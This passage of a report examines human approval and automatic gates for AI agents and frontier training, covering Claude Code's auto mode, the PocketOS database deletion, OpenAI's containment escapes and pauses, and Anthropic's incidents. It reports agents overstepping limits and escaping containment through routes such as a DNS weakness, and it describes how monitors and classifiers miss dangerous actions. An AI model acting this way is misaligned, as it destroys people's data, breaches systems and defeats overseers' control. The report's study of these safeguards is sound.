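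OSHA's advice also sorts changes by how much is at stake, much as companies do with software changes. An authorised person with a checklist may be enough for a minor change whose effects are well understood. A complex change may need a formal hazard study and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. Operators may adjust the process within its established limits, but going outside them counts as a change and needs approval.

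The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", defined as one that satisfies the design specification. Some exemption is necessary, because a plant that had to study the hazards of every replacement part would soon do those studies less carefully. But the exemption works only if the specification includes everything that matters for safety. The new high-level switch at Buncefield would have met a specification that required only an independent switch. If the specification had also required the switch to stay active after a test without a separate lock, the new switch would not have met it, and somebody would have had to examine the difference.

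IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, has pointed out that the switch was of a new type and that the depot fitted it without a management of change assessment. The site's safety report, a document similar to the safety cases that AI developers have begun to write, required such an assessment for critical equipment. As at Swedbank, staff ignored a written requirement and nothing stopped them from going ahead.

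The US rule exempts flammable liquids in unpressurised tanks if they stay below their boiling point without refrigeration, so it would probably not have covered a petrol tank like the one at Buncefield. Such a tank may have these controls only if the company adopts them voluntarily or another law requires them.

### AI in industrial control

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published advice on using AI to help run power stations, water works and other critical infrastructure. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, helped to lead the work. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) concludes that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such places, partly because they can produce plausible but false information. It also recommends limiting any AI system's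 active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

CISA does not object to ordinary safety instrumented systems, which constantly make safety decisions without asking a person. Plants give this authority to their simplest machines because engineers can thoroughly test a system that applies a fixed rule to a few measurements. Language models are harder to test because developers usually build some randomness into them, so the same input may produce different answers. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than one time in 200, a company would need about 600 independent tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real emergencies.

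CISA's advice allows AI in the earlier layers. It describes predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and recommend maintenance, with language models mostly confined to business networks. If a system only makes recommendations, staff can handle them through the plant's existing change-management procedure. Systems that control equipment directly need more caution, because a problem can grow before an operator notices it. CISA recommends that these systems have safety thresholds that bring in a person, and fallbacks that return the process to conventional automation or manual control.

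Management of change is harder to apply to a model than to a valve. A retrained model is a revised computer program, so under OSHA's guidelines it should count as a change. It would be hard to call it a replacement in kind, because few specifications could describe everything the old model did. CISA also warns that changes to the production process can affect a model's performance, so a model can become less accurate even when nobody has altered it. A plant that switches to a new raw material may therefore need to retest its models.

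The fallback to manual control also depends on operators who still know how to run the plant. CISA warns that relying heavily on AI can erode those skills, and that false alarms from AI systems can distract operators and cause further mistakes. Either would reduce the credit analysts can give to a human response. If the operator in the tank example failed to respond one time in three instead of one time in ten, the expected time between accidents would fall from 20,000 years to 6,000, even if the shutdown system stayed the same. CISA recommends that operators keep practising manual skills and learn to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses.

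## Permission prompts for AI coding agents: a measured test of human approval

Most of the commands that coding agents run only read files or run tests, but one might delete a folder or change a live database. Agents have usually dealt with this risk by stopping to ask for the user's approval, and a user may face dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, measured how well people answer such requests. When 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command, 910 allowed it.

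### How a coding agent asks

In Claude Code's manual mode, the program displays a proposed command and waits until the user approves or refuses it. The agent can't override this block, but the user can dismiss it with one keystroke. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists several alternatives, including these:

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the project |
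| Plan | Explore the project before changing it |
| Auto | Anything that an automatic check does not block |
| Bypass permissions | Almost anything (Anthropic recommends this only on isolated machines) |

Other companies sort requests by stakes too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three tiers in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for approval before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

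Many people avoid the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Without an automatic check, these users' commands would realistically have run unchecked.

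Experienced users also rely less on approving actions beforehand and more on stopping the agent when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This kind of supervision works only if the harm happens slowly enough for the user to interrupt it.

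### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a separate language model that decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) introduced it as a remedy for approval fatigue. It has three stakes tiers:

- **Reading and searching** run at once, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules permit.
- **Edits to files inside the project** also run at once, because the user can review and reverse them later.
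- **Everything else**, including most commands and any change outside the project, goes to the classifier.

The classifier has more than 20 rules for what to block. They cover irreversible destruction, sending private data elsewhere, weakening security and interfering with systems that other people share. The classifier also compares the action with what the user asked for. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the deletion, because that job may belong to someone else.

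Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands but removes the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. A fast filter first examines each action and blocks any that seem doubtful. A slower check then reviews only the blocked actions.

The slower check makes auto mode less irritating but also less safe. In Anthropic's March tests, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous ones that agents had attempted in real sessions. Adding the slower check cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 dangerous actions in the sample, the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a request to "clean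 up" a proposed code change does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the change's history.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer method. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if nobody is there to ask. This only partly limits a persistent agent. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, the miss rate in Anthropic's later test, at least one of three attempts would get through about 30% of the time.

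On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

### What the testers approved

Users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures, compared with 93% in March. As with the approval boards that rejected almost nothing, little can be inferred from a high approval rate alone, because most commands are safe.

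Anthropic's experiment avoided the difficulty by showing people a command known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired the testers through a research firm, and they knew the work only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

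| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| **Total** | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals and the two cells where the decisions differed, and the other two follow by subtraction.

The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. They would have caught about 16 if people and the classifier made their mistakes independently, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder than usual for people. Industrial safeguards can fail together too, as when one stuck gauge disables both an alarm and a shutdown. Keeping the prompts as a second check on everything auto mode allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

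Testers also did worse as they saw more prompts. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is a much more direct measure of approval fatigue than the study of clinicians' reminders described earlier, because testers should have refused every one of these commands. However, Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the number of earlier prompts, and the testers who got through 50 may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

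Fatigue is also the smaller part of the problem, since testers who had seen few prompts still missed five in every six dangerous commands. They may already have had the habit of clicking "approve", like the Citigroup trader who dismissed hundreds of warnings at once, or they may not have understood the commands.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells Claude Code, and it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Its comparison also used "clearly dangerous" commands, which a classifier with explicit rules probably catches best. An earlier version of the classifier caught 83% of the 52 real actions in March, where the danger often depended on what the user had meant.

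Anthropic also didn't publish how many safe commands each side blocked in the experiment. This matters because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. Auto mode's 0.4% rate of wrong blocks in March suggests that it wasn't refusing everything, but that rate was measured on different actions.

The test's most serious weakness is that the testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs. They had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, and may reasonably have assumed that a test environment was safe. Engineers would presumably be more careful with a command that would erase their own company's data. But to match auto mode, they would have to notice danger more than six times as often as the testers did. The classifier therefore probably catches more dangerous commands than people routinely clicking through prompts in ordinary work too, though perhaps by a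 much smaller margin than 89% to 13.6%.

Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker. From May to June 2026, the company examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Agents did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

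Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. If people kept manual approval for their riskiest systems, it would look worse than it is. Uneven flagging could also create a gap by itself. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, and six in each caused serious harm. The safety systems might flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they also flagged attempts that auto mode had blocked. The rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Nothing suggests that the flagging was this uneven, but the published figures can't rule it out.

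Outside opinion is favourable but cautious. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but pointed to the remaining 11% and wanted more independent verification of Anthropic's safety results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode for Anthropic with artificial attacks and helped reduce the miss rate on them from 12% to 7%. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode with substitute models in an independent benchmark and found that approvers who see only a command's text miss harm hidden in the code it runs.

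Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems (those that customers depend on) themselves rather than rely on auto mode. In March it wrote that for someone who already checks every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". The testers' results don't contradict this advice, because setting aside half an hour to examine one database change is a different task from clearing a prompt to get back to work.

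### What a prompt is worth

The background section's rule for when review pays assumed that a machine was wrong twice in 1,000 actions, that a review cost $100, and that the reviewer caught four errors in five. Using the testers' rate (*q* = 0.136) instead, the smallest loss that justifies a review is

$100 / (0.002 × 0.136) ≈ $368,000.

| Reviewer | Share of errors caught | Review pays if an error would lose more than |
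|---|---|---|
| The background section's example | 80% | $62,500 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | $294,000 |
| Testers on average | 13.6% | $368,000 |
| Testers after 50 prompts | 5% | $1 million |

If a click takes five seconds of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, it costs about 14 cents. The average tester's review would be worth that cost whenever an error could lose more than about $510, so prompts are much better than no check. The reason to replace them is that a classifier catches more errors and frees people's attention for something else.

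Auto mode leaves fewer errors for a person to find. If it catches 89% of them, about 0.22 dangerous actions per 1,000 get through. A careful $100 review that catches four in five of those is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $570,000. If reviewers caught what auto mode missed only as often as testers did, that threshold would be about $8.8 million. On these assumptions, it makes sense to review a change to a bank's payment system carefully even after auto mode has allowed it, but not to ask for another quick click on every command.

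### Why more approvals can make a system less safe

Turan uses a simulation to explore how many actions an automatic guard should send to a reviewer who tires. The guard gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. If the threshold is too high, the guard lets dangerous actions through without review, but if it is too low, harmless requests wear out the reviewer, who then approves dangerous ones.

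In the version described earlier, the reviewer begins to tire after 25 requests. One who has seen 30 requests still catches 90% of dangerous actions, but if the guard adds 30 harmless requests to the queue first, the reviewer catches only 30%. This is why safety peaks below full escalation. Turan also tried reviewers who tire sooner or later:

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
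|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, and one person decided which actions were dangerous.

Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that reviewers get worse, but suggests that Turan's curve is far too optimistic. Turan's simulated reviewer starts by catching every dangerous action and never catches less than 20% of them, whereas the testers started at about 17% and fell to about 5%. If the simulated reviewer caught at most 17%, at least 83% of dangerous actions would get through, however many actions the guard sent for review. Finding a better reviewer would then matter much more than finding the best share of actions to send.

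Even in Turan's version, the reviewer's capacity matters more than the share of requests sent for review. Sending the best share instead of every request lowers the percentage of dangerous actions that get through by 13 to 17 points. Raising the reviewer's capacity from 10 requests to 50 lowers it by 34 points at the best share.

This gives some support to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), who argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* for helping the reviewer rather than replacing them. They recommend pauses at important moments, displays that help people catch up on what the agent is doing, training in the signs of fatigue, and rotating reviewers. They also warn that people who rely on automation for long periods lose the skills they need to supervise it. That is a problem for auto mode's fallback, in which Claude Code consults the user after three blocks in a row. The user won't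 be tired of prompts, but may have little idea what the agent has been doing for the past hour.

### A deleted database and a deletion that never ran

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes the incident, drawing on an interview with PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane.

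The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and used one from an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also removed the backups that PocketOS could see. The deletion took nine seconds and had no confirmation step, so an experienced user who planned to interrupt the agent would have had no chance to do so. Crane had given the agent written safety rules, but no gate enforced them.

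Railway also waited 48 hours before deleting a volume when a person made the request through its dashboard, in case they changed their mind, but deleted it immediately when software made the request through its programming interface. Abdelwahab adds in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway recovered the data, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes.

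A permission prompt might not have saved the database. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, with nothing to show the volume held live data. A user who believed the agent was working in the staging environment could easily have approved the command. The 48-hour delay would have worked whatever the user believed, because it made the deletion reversible.

The other incident happened inside Anthropic, where auto mode is the default. During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It also queued deletions that would have shut down AI training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, and Anthropic reports that in such cases Claude either found a safer method or consulted the user.

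Anthropic chose this example to promote auto mode and doesn't estimate the damage the deletions would have done. Training jobs usually save their progress at intervals, so the loss might have been hours of computing rather than the whole result. Still, a careless command from an agent working on something else could bypass all the separate checks that AI laboratories have for large training runs.

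Auto mode might also have stopped the PocketOS deletion, since its rules cover both searching for usable credentials and destroying data. Safety in both cases did not depend on a tired person reading a command correctly.

### Plans are easier to review than commands

The same users who refused 3% of permission requests rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented to them. A plan describes what the agent intends to do and why, usually before it has changed anything. The user can compare the plan with what they wanted, whereas a single command often makes sense only to someone who has followed the previous 50.

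The two rates measure different things, because people often reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. Anthropic didn't put dangerous steps into plans to see whether testers would find them. The 39% rate is good evidence that people read plans and form opinions about them, but only indirect evidence that they would notice a danger.

Developers' habits are consistent with this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them from one large technology company. These users put considerable effort into drafting plans with the agent and dividing work into small tasks, but rarely watched it work. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), a design for supervising coding agents, 11 preferred that the agent check in at important milestones.

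Reviewing a plan also has a weakness, because the agent may not follow it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, and checked the plan instead of the code. This saves time, as approving more changes without comment did for reviewers of AI-written code, but it would miss an improvised action. The PocketOS agent seems to have decided to delete the volume only after it ran into the credentials problem, so a plan approved at the start would probably not have included the deletion.

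People should therefore approve plans, while software checks each command against the approved plan and makes deletions reversible where it can. That would leave people few individual actions to examine. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If users had to approve only those, they would see about one prompt per 125 actions, or 50 prompts in about 6,250 actions.

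## Gates on frontier AI training and release in 2026

AI laboratories face much larger decisions than the single command a permission prompt covers: whether to start or continue a frontier training run (one intended to produce one of the laboratory's most capable models), whether staff may use the new model in their work, and whether to release it to the public. They make these decisions largely under policies they wrote themselves. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice, after models got out of the environments meant to contain them. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, and later announced that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

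### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations and go ahead against the group's advice, though the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. An EU trading firm has less freedom, because it can't release a blocked order until its risk management function has verified the exception.

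The framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

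These thresholds are meant for severe harm, which the framework defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written in May 2026 to satisfy Californian and EU law, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from one incident. The companion document allows further development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, but OpenAI must record why it accepts that risk and what could invalidate the judgement.

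In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company admitted that the old rules were outdated. In late September it was still working on a framework for training. The procedures it described in November add new reviews but keep the advisory group and the board committee, so the people at the top seem to have the same powers as before.

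### From experiment to release

That account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The table splits the research stage in two. It draws mainly on a detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

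| Stage | What software does | What people review or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Isolates the model, monitors it, and stops the job if the model reaches the internet | Staff set the security requirements, but nobody checks each action |
| Frontier training run | Applies the same controls | Staff investigate serious alerts and can pause the run. Guidelines from September call for written safety evidence before a run continues |
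| Staff use | Blocks dangerous requests, monitors all use, and returns risky coding actions to the user | A safety review comes first |
| Public release | Blocks dangerous requests and can pause a suspicious task | Another safety review comes first, with outside testing of the most capable models. The leadership accepts or rejects the advisory group's recommendation |

The Safety Advisory Group may also examine decisions at the earlier stages.

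During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because the model has not finished its safety training. Once staff start using a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Containment then gives little protection, so the company depends more on alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. Before allowing this use, staff test whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replay records of past coding sessions to see how it would have behaved.

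Such tests can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in new ways after a limited number of staff began using it. OpenAI paused access, built tests for those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Staff use had served as a canary release, but to users with access to the company's own systems.

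### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

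日本時事新聞 reports that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another left messages on an internal service that supplies software packages, and also used it to reach the internet. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

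Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had weakened some of its other safeguards so that the test could measure the models' maximum ability. The models were less inclined than usual to refuse hacking tasks, and the test left out the classifiers that normally block dangerous ones. This was a reasonable way to measure ability, but it made the test's safety depend heavily on the isolation, much as a chemical plant depends more on its operators while its shutdown system is bypassed. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incident.

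The damage was far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm, but OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and brought in the security company CrowdStrike to advise on the investigation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an independent report.

### The August pause

OpenAI's first response was to stop running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each kind of job before letting it resume.

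On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the July incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. This may have been the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, which is sensible when gathering evidence may take weeks and work on the model would otherwise continue.

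OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. The company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, partly to collect evidence about how the models behaved.

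The same announcement describes a new rule for alerts, which works in four steps:

1. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces.
2. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.
3. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
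4. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Knight Capital had no such rule in 2012. People have to carry out OpenAI's rule, so it isn't a hard block, and many actions can still happen in the hour that the two 30-minute periods allow. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. If each agent took one action every ten seconds, they would take 3.6 million actions in that hour.

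OpenAI estimates that the monitoring costs about 20% of the computing used to run the models it monitors. The earlier rule for when review pays gives a rough idea of whether that is worthwhile. Suppose running the model during a training run costs $10 million, so monitoring adds $2 million. If the run has a 1% chance of a serious breach and monitoring would prevent four-fifths of the loss, it pays for itself when a breach would cost more than

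$2 million / (0.01 × 0.8) = $250 million.

If the chance of a breach is 5%, the figure falls to $50 million. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real ones, but two escapes in three months suggest that 1% is too low for the whole year.

The monitoring also has to cover the right jobs. Before the July incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on staff use and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported gaps in the monitoring system as of late July, and OpenAI has since extended its coverage.

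### Astra reaches the threshold

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for hacking. Given the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

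The evidence included a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model faced extremely hard hacking tasks and had the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for Sol.

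This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the first test after it knew what had gone wrong, so a good result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. A model may also behave differently during testing, which the Preparedness Framework calls sandbagging and lists among the areas that need more research. An 8.5% failure rate is still high if an attacker can keep trying, which is presumably why OpenAI added classifiers and limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

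OpenAI decided that Astra was safe enough to release only 25 days after the first warning about it. The company set the threshold, chose the safeguards and judged whether they were sufficient. It may have judged correctly, but it did not need approval from anyone outside the company.

### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, another agent escaped its training environment. During a training task that involved searching for information, it used a weakness in DNS, the system that matches internet names with addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot.

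Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But 日本時事新聞 reports that the job ran for another two and a half hours, much longer than the 30 minutes that OpenAI's rule seems to allow. The delay may be partly technical, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed.

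OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It investigated the cause and blocked the route in two independent layers, so that one mistake would not open it again. The escape seems to have been much less harmful than the one in July, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the August repairs had proved insufficient. Unlike Knight's repairs after its first trading error, those repairs had been broad, strengthening the isolation of OpenAI's research systems in general. Broad repairs can still miss a route, and a model that tries many approaches will sometimes find it.

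### Safety cases

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for a more demanding gate. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries.

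A company that only runs tests can proceed on thin evidence, because poor tests may find no problems. Requiring a safety case would hold the run until someone had explained why it is safe, and a missing test would show up as a gap in that explanation.

OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Unlike an engineer writing a safety case for a valve, who knows what the valve can do, a company about to train a more capable model is partly trying to find out what the model can do. Its safety case therefore has to rely on containment and monitoring, both of which had just run into problems.

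A safety case also needs a reader with the authority to reject it. If the existing division of power applies, that reader is OpenAI's leadership, which also wants the model. The safety case is useful only if staff follow it. The operators of the Buncefield fuel depot, for example, ignored a requirement in their own safety report.

### A central halt within 35 seconds

By November OpenAI had a better way to stop a job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Because the system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, a researcher's program doesn't need its own stop function, and a fault in the program can't prevent the halt.

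If Control Room fails, the models stop producing output, just as the plant valves close in a power cut. A fault in Control Room could therefore interrupt a lot of harmless research, but that loss is much easier to repair than an escape.

The 35-second delay comes from a temporary store of permissions, which the software checks before letting a model continue. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If 10,000 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and 3.6 million during an hour of detection and investigation. Further gains would therefore have to come mostly from noticing and deciding sooner.

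OpenAI has automated the response to the clearest kind of breach. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job and calls the security team without waiting for a person to decide. This works because the condition is simple and should never occur in that environment. Deciding whether an agent is misusing tools it is allowed to use takes more judgement, so the 30 minutes of human investigation still make sense in those cases.

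Halting a model cannot retrieve what it has already sent, so OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access. It confines each job with three layers: restrictions on what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer underneath, and a barrier between the whole cluster and the internet. OpenAI continually tests these layers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them.

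### Anthropic: a threshold without a promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promises to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Its safety policy still has thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but reaching one no longer commits the company to pause alone. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that outsiders can criticise.

One of the thresholds is met if Anthropic observes AI speeding up AI research or expects it to. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

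Outside evidence suggests that some acceleration had already happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used internal company data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

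For comparison, one of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. The measures and baselines differ, so the two figures can't be compared exactly, but a doubling would probably be well below OpenAI's threshold. Whether a company crosses a threshold therefore depends partly on where the company set it.

Announcing the threshold early has some value even without a pause, because it gives outsiders time to respond. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redaction leaves the public relying on METR's word for an important part of the assessment.

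### Simulations connected to the internet

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have installed it.

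Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

The people running these tests treated them as low-stakes because they believed the environment was sealed, so breaking into a computer would harm nobody. The environment was not sealed, and the same command against a real company is an intrusion, which the person who approved the test had never agreed to. Like the companies behind the large software outages, the laboratories had put a dangerous action in a lenient tier.

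An automatic check before each test could catch many of these errors. Software would try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, and the test would start only if every attempt failed. The check would not find every route, as OpenAI's trouble with DNS shows, but it should detect an environment that someone connected by mistake.

Better judgement from the model would be a second safeguard. A model could stop and ask when it finds signs that a target is real. But a convincing simulation also contains such signs, and a model that stops whenever it is unsure will seem worse at hacking than it is. Laboratories may have to accept somewhat less accurate measurements in exchange for safer tests, though they could recover some of the accuracy by making the isolation easy for the model to verify.

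### Can a company stop itself?

OpenAI's record gives some support to those who trust companies to do this. It halted important work twice, reports that the security changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and has disclosed embarrassing failures. Its disclosure policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group decides disputed cases.

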